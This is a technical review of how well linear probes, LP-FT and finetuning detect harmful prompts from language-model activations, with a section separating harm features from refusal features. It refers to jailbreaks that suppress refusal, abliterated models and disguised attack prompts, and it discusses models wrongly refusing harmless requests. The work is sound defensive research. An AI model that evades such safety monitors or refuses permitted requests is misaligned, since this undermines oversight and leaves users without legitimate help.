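Training the head first helps because the gradient that reaches the backbone is proportional to the errors on the training examples. A random head makes large errors at first, and finetuning reduces them partly by changing the features. A trained head has already removed most of those errors, so finetuning changes the features less. Proposition 3.7 of Kumar and colleagues covers the extreme case, where the pretrained features are perfect. Under the same conditions on angles as before, finetuning from a random head has a positive OOD error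 throughout finetuning. LP-FT has none, because the gradient is already zero when its second stage begins, as in the earlier worked example.

This result is very limited, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. If the features are perfect, the probe alone has zero OOD error, so the second stage is unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper bound on the error of LP-FT for imperfect features.

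A small extension of the earlier worked example shows what can happen with imperfect features. Let the true weights be $(1.2,\ 0,\ 1.6)$, and let the training inputs cover the first two axes equally and never the third. The pretrained feature is $(0.48,\ 0.36,\ 0.8)$, which wrongly responds to the second axis. Finetuning leaves the third entry at 0.8, and it stops when the first two coefficients are correct, so that $b_1 = 1.2/v$ and $b_2 = 0$. The invariant then gives

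$$v^2 - \frac{1.44}{v^2} = v_0^2 - 0.36,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting head. Plain finetuning starts at $v_0 = 0$ and ends at $v \approx 1.02$. The best probe is $v = 1.6$, and LP-FT starts there and ends at $v \approx 1.65$.

| | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Third coefficient (no training data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.20 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Probe | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Finetuning from a zero head | 1.20 | 0 | 0.81 |
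| LP-FT | 1.20 | 0 | 1.32 |

LP-FT fits the training directions as well as finetuning does and keeps the third coefficient near the probe's value, so any error in that value carries over. In this one-feature model, the third coefficient always ends slightly above the probe's, so if the probe's value were already too high, LP-FT would increase the error slightly.

The image results mostly fit this pattern. LP-FT had the best ID accuracy on five of the six training sets. It beat the probe OOD by the most on the two CIFAR-10 tests (5.6 and 10.8 points), where the probe's ID accuracy was far below finetuning's. Where the probe was already good, the second stage raised OOD accuracy only a little or lowered it slightly. On Entity-30, the probe scored 63.2 OOD and LP-FT 62.3, a difference within the noise. When Kumar and colleagues repeated Living-17 with two CLIP backbones, the probe alone had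 the best OOD accuracy both times, by about 1.5 points.

LP-FT also moved the features about 9 times less than finetuning did on the satellite images, and over 1,000 times less on DomainNet. Some of this difference comes from the learning rate rather than from training the head first. On ImageNet, for example, the learning rates tried in the second stage of LP-FT were ten times lower than those tried for plain finetuning.

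### What happens in a language model

Tomihari and Sato studied LP-FT in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 13 text classification datasets. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the influence of one input on another. For inputs $x$ and $x_i$, it gives the change in the network's output on $x$ when training takes one small step on $x_i$. For a network with features $\phi$ and head $V$, the kernel at the start of training splits into two parts:

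$$K(x, x_i) = \big(\phi_0(x)\cdot\phi_0(x_i) + 1\big)\,I \;+\; V_0\,\Theta(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top.$$

The first part is the influence that passes through changes to the head, and it also occurs in a probe. The second part passes through changes to the features and occurs only in finetuning. $\Theta$ is the feature kernel from the earlier formula for how far features move.

The starting head $V_0$ appears twice in the second part, so a large head can change the outputs a lot while the features barely move.

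Probing does produce large heads. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow, and during probing only the head can make them grow. When Tomihari and Sato trained on Amazon reviews, the norm of the head (the overall size of its weights) rose from 0.95 to about 120 during the probing stage of LP-FT. Under plain finetuning it stayed at 0.95, because the network separated the classes by changing its features. On another dataset, they estimated that changes in the features accounted for 20% of the initial change in output with a random head and essentially 100% with a probed head.

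The features moved about 20 units under plain finetuning on most datasets and usually 2 to 3 units under LP-FT. To separate the effect of the head's size from that of its accuracy, Tomihari and Sato multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, even when the head was random. Even with large heads, LP-FT moved the features less than plain finetuning did, so the head's accuracy also matters.

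The asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is harder to find in these data. For the model finetuned on Amazon reviews, features moved by 19 to 20 units on ID reviews and by 17 to 20 on three OOD sets. Finetuning a transformer evidently moves its features on both kinds of input, much as the kernel analysis suggests.

The accuracy results from the same experiment are also weaker than the image results. The task was to label the sentiment of a text, with 3,000 training reviews:

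| Method | Amazon (ID) | Dynasent (OOD) | SemEval (OOD) | SST-5 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Finetuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| LP, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

The probe lost to finetuning on all three OOD sets, once by 16 points. This resembles the MoCo-v1 case, in which the frozen features weren't good enough. RoBERTa's frozen features did badly on other tasks too. On paraphrase detection, for example, the probe reached 73% and finetuning 88%. LP-FT improved on finetuning only slightly, if at all. It scored about one point higher on two OOD sets and slightly lower on the third, while scores typically varied by one to three points between seeds.

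The LoRA results are a problem for the distortion account. LoRA from a random head moved the OOD features by roughly 7 to 9 units, and training the head first cut that to about 2. Yet OOD accuracy fell on all three sets, by 6.4 points on SemEval. Preserving the pretrained features isn't enough for good OOD accuracy when those features are mediocre.

Training the head first did help LoRA on some in-distribution tests. On SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, LoRA stayed at chance (50.9%) when it started from a random head but reached 94.2% when it started from a probed head. A badly chosen learning rate may have caused the low score, though.

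The drawback of a large head is overconfidence. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the worst gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for finetuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all outputs by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26. For a two-class safety classifier, this division doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so it matters only if an operator treats the scores as probabilities.

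No published work appears to test LP-FT on toxicity or harm labels. The closest evidence is the sentiment experiment above, which used a much weaker backbone than those developers now probe. Finetuning does move the features that encode harm. In *SaLoRA* (2025), linear probes separated harmful from harmless exchanges using the original activations of Llama-2-chat-7B. After LoRA finetuning, the same probes lost more than 10% of their accuracy at every layer. Refitting the probes to the new activations might have restored their accuracy, so the harm information may have moved without disappearing.

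### Does LP-FT prevent distortion or delay it?

LP-FT relies on the first stage finding a head that needs little further change. Boursier and Flammarion examined a case where the first stage can't find such a head, because the two-layer network lacks one of its 21 features. The best available head uses the other 20 features to compensate, which gives them the wrong weights even with infinitely many examples. Once the second stage starts to learn the missing feature, the head has to change again, and the other 20 features change with it.

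Boursier and Flammarion measured the damage to the old features by refitting the head to the original pretraining task and recording the error. By the end of training, LP-FT had damaged these features about as much as plain finetuning. LP-FT's test error was low in the early passes through the data and then rose, so stopping early would have helped here.

Their alternative, two-timescale finetuning, trains the head much faster than the backbone throughout. In the idealized version, the head reaches its optimum after every tiny change in the features. The unit that will learn the missing feature starts with very small weights. In these dynamics, a unit's weight vector $w$ changes direction at a rate proportional to $1/\|w\|^2$, so this unit learns the new feature before the other units change noticeably. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed grows with the input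 dimension $d$ but not with the number $m$ of old features. Learning everything from scratch would take at least on the order of $md$ examples. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features, and a $d$ larger than a multiple of $m^2$.

Kumar and colleagues tried a mild version of this on Living-17, with a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the backbone. It raised finetuning's OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, but LP-FT reached 82.6%. The two papers' results are compatible. A factor of ten is far from the idealized limit, and the Living-17 backbone probably had most of the features it needed, so the probed head was nearly right. Boursier and Flammarion also trained to near-zero training error, while Kumar and colleagues stopped early. For a harm detector, the choice would depend on whether the backbone lacks a feature the labels require.

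### Other ways to protect features

Another approach adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the backbone's weights $\theta$ towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$. On Living-17 it gave 80.0% OOD accuracy, slightly less than using a higher learning rate for the head. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments it worked about as well as two-timescale training, but only when the penalty did not apply to the head.

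Another option is to finetune normally and then average the weights from before and after finetuning. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) found that this eased the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in image models. Kumar and colleagues cite that result but did not test the method on their own ten shifts.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tests a penalty on changes in a language model's features rather than its weights. It uses Pythia-160M, a small model with ten public pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed. The task was to combine two facts about invented people that the model had learned only separately. Plain finetuning of the worst run reached an OOD accuracy of 0.222. Holding its features near their pretrained values raised that to between 0.244 and 0.291, depending on the layer. Pulling them towards the features of a better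 pretraining run helped much more, raising accuracy to 0.403.

LP-FT may need a further step when labels are scarce. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *FACT* that LP-FT suits large training sets, but that its finetuning stage overfits when there are few labelled images. Their method runs both stages, then freezes the finetuned backbone and trains a small new classifier on its features. Like a probe, this final classifier is trained on frozen features, but finetuning has already changed them.

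### Classifiers that answer in words

All of this matters less if the classifier never has a random head. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation $h$ by a vector for that word. If a developer asks whether a prompt is safe and compares the scores of two answers, the difference is

$$(u_{\text{unsafe}} - u_{\text{safe}})\cdot h.$$

This is a linear head whose weights come from pretraining. If the model can answer the question at all before finetuning, those weights already point in roughly the right direction. The theory would then predict smaller initial errors, smaller feature changes and less distortion than with a new random head. I am inferring this from the linear theory and know of no direct test.

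There are also few formal results for a pretrained backbone with a randomly initialized head. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) notes that earlier theory did not directly cover this case, and gives a bound for very wide networks.

Whether the premise holds depends on the model. Alderete and colleagues compared the scores of "safe" and "unsafe" in two untrained classifiers. Their 400-million-parameter base model classified 48% of ID prompts correctly, averaged over the two classes, which is no better than chance. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions got 79%. The small model's ready-made head was therefore useless at the start, so the theory predicts little benefit from keeping it.

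The results after finetuning match that prediction. On WildJailbreak, which includes prompts rewritten to get past safeguards, the small model with all weights trained scored 57.7% using its own output words and 56.5% using a new head. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the scores were 77.8% and 77.1%. The differences were similarly small with LoRA. But the word-based version read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, while the version with a new head read 256. Since 81% of the rewritten harmful prompts in WildJailbreak are longer than 128 tokens, the comparison may understate the value of the pretrained output layer. A better test would be to finetune the 8-billion-parameter model both ways, with the same prompt length, and measure how far its features move.

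A meaningful starting head isn't always necessary, however. Mehri and Schütze finetuned models to answer with arbitrary animal names, such as "crab" for every place in Europe, so the pretrained vectors for the answers carried no useful information about the task. The probe's accuracy before finetuning still predicted how well the models generalized. The models' wrong answers tended to match the probe's top guesses more closely than they matched the answers the original model would have given. Finetuning through the output words seems to use much the same linear structure as a probe, even when the words start out unrelated to the task.

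## Do language models already represent harm and refusal?

The linear theory favors a probe only if the backbone already has the features that the labels require. For harmful prompts, researchers usually find such features, even in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained in how to answer users or when to refuse. How good the features look depends heavily on which benign prompts the test includes.

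### Separating harmful prompts from benign ones

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear directions in twelve small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from four families. Each fit used only 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. It did nearly as well on harmful prompts from two collections not used for fitting, with an average AUROC of at least 0.96.

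These were clean, direct requests, and most of the benign prompts were ordinary instructions. Tsatsos (2026) used a harder contrast in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The XSTest prompt set pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on kinds of prompts not used in training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate collection whose benign prompts also sound harmful, the same probes scored only 0.669 to 0.840.

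The results by layer also depend on the difficulty of the test. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, it fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 and recovered only near the end of the 24-layer network, so a middle layer, the usual choice, would have been a poor one. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a harder dataset rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average projection of harmful prompts on a harm direction also grew steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while benign prompts stayed near zero.

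Early layers mostly carry information about individual words, which is enough to do well on an easy test. Maruyama and Pace tested the open model Olmo 3 7B at 39 checkpoints of its training (*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*). On the usual kind of test, where the benign prompts aren't matched to the harmful ones, AUROC was already very high near random initialization. When the benign prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones, AUROC started near chance and rose with training. So some of the harm signal is learned, but a high score on unmatched prompts can't show how much.

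A probe's detection rate also depends on which tokens it reads. Chat models wrap each prompt in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer's probes caught 69% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives when they read the last token of the bare prompt. With the template added, they caught 91% at the new last token, just before the answer begins. Probes that used the maximum of each activation coordinate over all tokens of the bare prompt caught 81%.

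### Before and after instruction tuning

Both Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos fitted separate probes to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tests differ between the two halves of this table, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Model | Study | Base: AUROC | Instruction-tuned: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llorente-Saguer | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llorente-Saguer | 0.987 | 0.979 |
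| Llama-3.2-1B | Llorente-Saguer | 0.980 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Llorente-Saguer | 0.970 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tsatsos | 0.878 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tsatsos | 0.908 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tsatsos | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Tsatsos | 0.931 | 0.948 |

Instruction tuning added at most about 0.05 and made almost no difference on the easier test. An earlier paper by Llorente-Saguer, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), found base models slightly ahead in two small Qwen families, by 0.015 and 0.017. So most of the readable signal comes from pretraining. But the table may understate what tuning adds, because both studies gave the tuned models prompts without the chat template.

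Removing refusal doesn't remove the signal either. Llorente-Saguer tested "abliterated" models, which are chat models whose weights hobbyists have edited so that they can no longer refuse. Their AUROC was within 0.007 of the original chat models' in every family. The share of harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives changed more, falling from 83% to 72% in Qwen2.5, but the uncertainty is large.

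Tuning barely changes how readable harm is, but it does change the direction in which a probe finds it. In Olmo, the largest single shift came with supervised finetuning, the first stage after pretraining. In Tsatsos's four families, instruction tuning rotated the direction by 17° to 34°, but a probe trained on the base model still worked on the tuned one, with AUROC changing by between -0.006 and +0.027. Gemma-3 was an exception in Llorente-Saguer's experiments. Its direction rotated by 73°, and the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model at 1% false positives. A direction fitted to the tuned model detected 75%, so the information was still present but in a different direction. The probes that lost accuracy in *SaLoRA* may have done so for the same reason.

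### Harmful content, actual refusals and proper refusals

A label of "unsafe" or "refuse" can mean that the content is harmful, that the model will refuse, or that it should refuse. The three agree on most plain prompts but differ in the cases that matter most to a safety classifier.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Does the model refuse? | Should it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for bomb-making instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
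| The same request, disguised so that the model complies (a jailbreak) | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to kill a Python process, sent to an overcautious model | No | Yes | No |
| A harmless request that the operator's rules forbid | No | Depends on the model | Yes |

The case in the last row is more common than it may seem. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026) sorted 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse, and found only 296 clearly harmful. Of the rest, 29 were dual-use, 33 broke a policy without being clearly harmful, and 32 were not harmful. A probe trained to flag the whole collection would learn something broader than harm.

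Earlier work often treated harm and refusal as one feature. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a direction in chat models that controls refusal. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so it also works as a harm detector.

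In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the model's mistakes to distinguish how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. They computed the average activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and for harmless prompts that it accepted. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful prompts that the model accepted and for harmless prompts that it refused.

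- At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness. An accepted harmful prompt was closer to the other harmful prompts.
- At the last token of the template, they grouped by behavior. An accepted harmful prompt was closer to the accepted harmless ones.

In Llama 2, the harm direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

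Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt's activations makes the model refuse, so refusal alone doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless prompt. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

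The first result is good evidence that the harm direction does more than trigger refusals. The second result is weaker evidence because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, and the refusal direction could simply make such words more likely, regardless of what the model has computed about harm. In a discussion of the work on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues agree that the refusal direction mostly produces refusal words and may not correspond to a general concept of declining.

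A detector trained on a model's own refusals and used to detect harm would therefore miss jailbreaks that suppress refusal, even where the harm signal is still strong, and flag harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them, with safety refusals in a separate cluster from these other refusals.

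A detector meant to predict refusals has the opposite problem. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmful requests share one direction, but the directions for mistaken refusals of safe requests vary with the task. A probe that learned refusal only from harmful requests would probably miss many mistaken refusals.

Even with correct labels, a probe trained to detect harm can score well by detecting refusal instead, because the two nearly always coincide on plain prompts. This is most likely at the last template token, given the groupings that Zhao and colleagues found, and Llorente-Saguer's probes scored best there. That test had no jailbreaks, so the 91% may partly measure how well a probe predicts refusal. Probing late layers might help, since *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely coupled at mid-depth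 and most separate in late layers.

### Is there one harm direction or many?

"Harm" covers very different subjects, from weapons to employment scams. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes averaged about 0.90 accuracy on held-out test data. The researchers then combined them into one detector that took the highest of the 55 scores, and tested it on harmful prompts from HarmBench and on school mathematics problems. On this test, where guessing would give 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.65 for probes on the outputs of the attention layers and 0.60 for probes on the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that most probes read.

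The detector flags a prompt when any of 55 probes fires. It mostly erred by labeling harmful prompts safe, especially in the earliest and latest layers, even though such a rule ought to raise too many false alarms. Each probe had learned from just ten harmful and ten safe prompts, probably too few to learn a subcategory. The weapons probe, for instance, gave some of its highest scores to the place names "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

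Shah and colleagues also found that the 55 weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared size. This direction could represent harm in general, but it could also partly separate Alpaca, the instruction collection that supplied every probe's safe prompts, from everything else. Other directions were usable too. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, average accuracy was still about 0.87.

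Maruyama and Pace got a different result with 1,000 prompts for each of seven subcategories. In Olmo, the directions for violence, drugs and financial crime were close together, but the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from them throughout training. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary between risk categories and that refusal directions vary less. A probe trained on a few kinds of harm may therefore miss others, even if the backbone represents all of them.

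### Two directions, 73 degrees apart

The direction depends on how the researcher extracts the activations, even when the prompts and layer are the same. Llorente-Saguer compared two extraction methods on chat-formatted prompts in the four instruction-tuned models. One took the maximum over tokens, and the other took the last token, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. The two directions were on average 73° apart, yet each had an AUROC of about 0.99 on activations from its own method. They still averaged 0.98 and 0.94 on activations from the other method.

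This is possible because a probe's accuracy depends on two quantities. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the average harmful and average benign activation, and $w$ is a direction of length one, the separation between the classes is

$$\frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{s_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the spread of scores within each class. A direction 73° from $\Delta$ captures only $\cos 73° \approx 0.29$ of the difference. But if the spread along it is also 0.29 times as large, it separates the classes equally well.

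Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. Last-token AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40, while AUROC with maximum pooling changed by at most 0.02. So the two methods rely on largely different information, which may or may not come from a single feature inside the model. The exact angle deserves less weight, because Tsatsos found that a few coordinates with very large values can dominate angles between unscaled activations, and for one model the cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used.

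### Readable does not mean used

A probe can find a pattern that plays no part in the model's behavior. Llorente-Saguer's models have 896 to 2,048 activation coordinates, and each fit used 200 prompts. With at least as many coordinates as prompts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training prompts under any labeling, including a random one. Success on new prompts rules out chance, but it shows only that some combination of activations correlates with harm, and later layers might not use that combination.

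This may not matter for a detector, since a probe only needs a signal that stays reliable on the prompts it will classify, but it does for claims about how a model recognizes harm. To test those claims, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, as Zhao and colleagues did with their question about harm.

Maruyama and Pace ran a similar test on Olmo's final chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and benign prompts. Adding harm directions from late in training pushed refusals close to 100% in some cases. Subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly, so refusal probably depends on other signals too.

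## Which detects harm better when both learn from the same labels?

Finetuning usually detects harm better than a probe when both use the same backbone and labels (comparison A). Most published results favoring probes come from comparisons with a smaller finetuned backbone (B) or a ready-made guard model (C).

### Retraining none, one or all of the layers

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most systematic test. They trained all their classifiers on the same set of roughly 70,000 prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts, and many are disguised, for example with a cipher, a foreign language or a jailbreak template.

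Some of the test data were out of distribution. The harmful prompts were about 4,000 synthetic ones, some disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training set, and 2,500 attacks that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model. The harmless prompts included some from OR-Bench, many of which sound harmful.

The three probes used activations from the largest of five models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The mean-pooled probe averaged activations across tokens, and the suffix probe used those at the last token of an appended question. The moving-average probe was trained like the mean-pooled probe, but at test time it scored each token separately and kept the highest running average.

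Cunningham and colleagues also finetuned all five models. The table shows which finetuned model each classifier roughly matched, and identifies each finetuned model by its running cost as a share of the largest model's.

| Classifier on the largest model | Finetuned model with similar performance |
|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | None (worse than the smallest, at 0.6%) |
| Moving-average probe | Between the 2% and 9% models |
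| Suffix probe | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Last layer retrained | The 25% model |
| All layers retrained | The largest model itself |

In the type A comparison, full finetuning of the largest model beat every probe on that model. The mean-pooled probe did worst, although it differs from the moving-average probe only in how it combines tokens.

Retraining a single layer closed most of the gap. Retraining more layers did not reliably help further, and all the partly retrained versions stayed slightly below the fully finetuned model. The best learning rate depended strongly on how many layers were retrained, so Cunningham and colleagues made the rate inversely proportional to that number. If they had used one rate for every version, the one-layer version might have looked much worse.

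The one-layer result also suggests that the probes did worse mainly because their readout is so simple, and only a little because the rest of the backbone stayed frozen. Retraining one layer leaves every layer below it frozen too, but the retrained layer can gather information from all the tokens again and combine features nonlinearly, while a linear probe can only take a weighted sum.

These conditions also suited finetuning, because labels were plentiful and the finetuned models made their predictions through their pretrained output layer, which should limit feature distortion.

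### Higher loss, equal test performance

The partly retrained classifiers showed something like the reversal between ID and OOD data. Cunningham and colleagues measured each classifier's loss on the last 100 of about 2,200 training batches. Training made only one pass through the data, so the classifiers had not seen these prompts before, and the loss measures ID performance.

The partly retrained versions had losses as high as those of much smaller finetuned models, yet they did far better on the test. Their losses were also significantly higher than those of fully finetuned models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger backbone generalizes better to unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that doesn't show up in the loss on familiar ones. Fully finetuned models may also reach a lower loss by learning quirks of the synthetic prompts, which don't help against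 a human attacker.

Part of the mismatch could arise because AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks prompts, while cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities it assigns. Suppose one classifier gives every harmful prompt a probability of 0.9 and every benign prompt 0.1, while another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Both rank every harmful prompt above every benign one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the average cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ for the first and $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ for the second. Training fewer weights for a single pass could plausibly lead to less confident predictions.

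Under either explanation, freezing layers is not an advantage in itself, since full finetuning of the same model gave a lower loss and slightly better test performance. The finding matters more for choosing between models, because a developer who compared validation losses would reject the one-layer classifier in favor of a smaller finetuned model that detects no more attacks.

### The same comparison on open models

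*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compares a probe with LoRA finetuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe, which is more elaborate than most, reads activations from all layers, averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, and then averages the eight highest window scores, so that one suspicious word can't decide the result. The LoRA classifier reads the same conversation and answers yes or no. The scores are log-space AUROC in percent, a metric that emphasizes performance at low false positive rates.

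| Subject | Training data | Probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Attacks that split up or disguise a request | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Chemical weapons | Synthetic single questions | 76.3 | 66.4 |
| High-stakes conversations | Synthetic messages from McKenzie and colleagues | 66.5 | 74.0 |

The chemical result is one of the few clear type A wins for a probe. It fits the distortion theory, because the training data were synthetic questions while the test set combined attacks by human testers with benign questions from science exams and real chats. But a shift between training and test data evidently isn't enough for the probe to win, because the high-stakes classifiers were also trained on synthetic data and tested on mostly real data, and LoRA won there by 7.5 points.

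Several of the researchers' choices could also have produced the chemical result. They chose which activations to read for each subject by how well each performed, apparently on the same test sets. For the chemical tests they used the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. On Llama, probes on these outputs scored 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream, which is more than the probe's lead over LoRA.

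The way a probe combines tokens mattered even more. Another design, which took the highest attention-weighted window, scored 93.4 and 19.6 on the two biological test sets. Its average of 56.5 is about 26 points below LoRA, so someone who tested only that design would have concluded that finetuning works much better.

LoRA got one pass through the data at one learning rate, while the probe got up to 20 passes with early stopping. Alderete and colleagues found that LoRA's validation accuracy on their 400-million-parameter encoder ranged from 68% to 87% across six learning rates, while full finetuning stayed between 83% and 87%. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, full finetuning did worse than LoRA on all three backbones and all three subjects. Either feature distortion or a poor learning rate could explain that result.

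The high-stakes data allow a second type A comparison that uses a different kind of finetuning. McKenzie and colleagues trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages GPT-4o wrote. They tested on six datasets that include medical records, posts about mental health, requests to use tools, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. To finetune a model, they replaced its output layer with a new linear head and trained all the weights. The distortion theory should apply best to this setup because the head is new, the training set is small, and the test data differ greatly from the training data.

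McKenzie and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B averaged an AUROC of 0.887. They compare it with prompted models and with models of about one billion parameters, but their main results also allow a comparison with a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the finetuned model did better overall than their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the best of which averaged about 0.916. Finetuning the 8B model therefore beat probing it by roughly 0.03 or more.

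This agrees with the LoRA result on the same backbone, training data and collections. That comparison didn't use the best probe for the task, but a better, attention-pooled probe averages 69.7 over the published scores for each collection, still more than four points below LoRA. The two experiments used different heads and finetuning methods, so a quirk of one setup probably doesn't explain why finetuning won.

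### When the probe gets the larger backbone

Probes do much better in comparisons with smaller finetuned models. McKenzie and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.3-70B beat finetuned models of about one billion parameters and a finetuned Gemma-3-12B, but lost to a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B. These are all type B results. McKenzie and colleagues did not finetune the 70-billion-parameter model because of technical limitations.

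The win over Gemma-3-12B is weak evidence. The 12-billion-parameter model did worse than an 8-billion one after the same training, for no obvious reason, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they tuned its training settings too little. Changing the batch size raised its AUROC on one development set from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Results for the finetuned models also varied a lot between random seeds.

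Four of the six test collections came with development data, which helped the researchers choose among probe designs and prompts. The other two were entirely new, and they gave opposite results:

- On Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every finetuned model clearly. The only monitor to do better was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.
- On Mental Health, the probes did worse than almost every other monitor, including most of the small ones. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why.

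What counts as high-stakes is especially unclear in Aya Redteaming, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that language models may judge this differently. The two best methods on that dataset share a backbone, so if models do differ, the probes' success there reflects Llama-3.3-70B more than the use of frozen features.

The prompted Llama-3.3-70B also beat the probes on average, with an AUROC of 0.929 (another table in the paper gives 0.970). It was not trained on the labels, although the researchers chose its prompt using labeled development data. So the backbone contained information that the probes did not extract from a single middle layer.

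The finetuned 8B model also stayed ahead of the probes at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language-model monitor led the probes 55% to 43%, but that monitor may have been prompted rather than finetuned. On one dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, the probes had a better overall curve than the finetuned models. Both caught few cases there when the threshold was strict, and a prompted model caught more.

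A later Anthropic study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026), gave its linear probe more information by training it on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The study compared this probe with two smaller finetuned models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. The training data covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

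The researchers set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. The attack success rate, which counts harmful answers that no flag interrupted, was about 1.4% for the probe. The probe did better than the smaller finetuned model and almost as well as Haiku 4.5.

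The probe let more attacks through when it used fewer layers, or when its training left out either the smoothing of scores over 16 tokens or the extra weight on the tokens that looked most harmful. It did worst when training left out both. A simpler probe on the same model would have lost by more.

The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the finetuned classifiers did. The researchers had set the thresholds to equalize false alarm rates only on ordinary conversations. Chemists and biologists are probably the benign users who matter most for a weapons detector. If the researchers had matched the thresholds on questions from these users instead, the probe would have needed a stricter threshold and missed more attacks.

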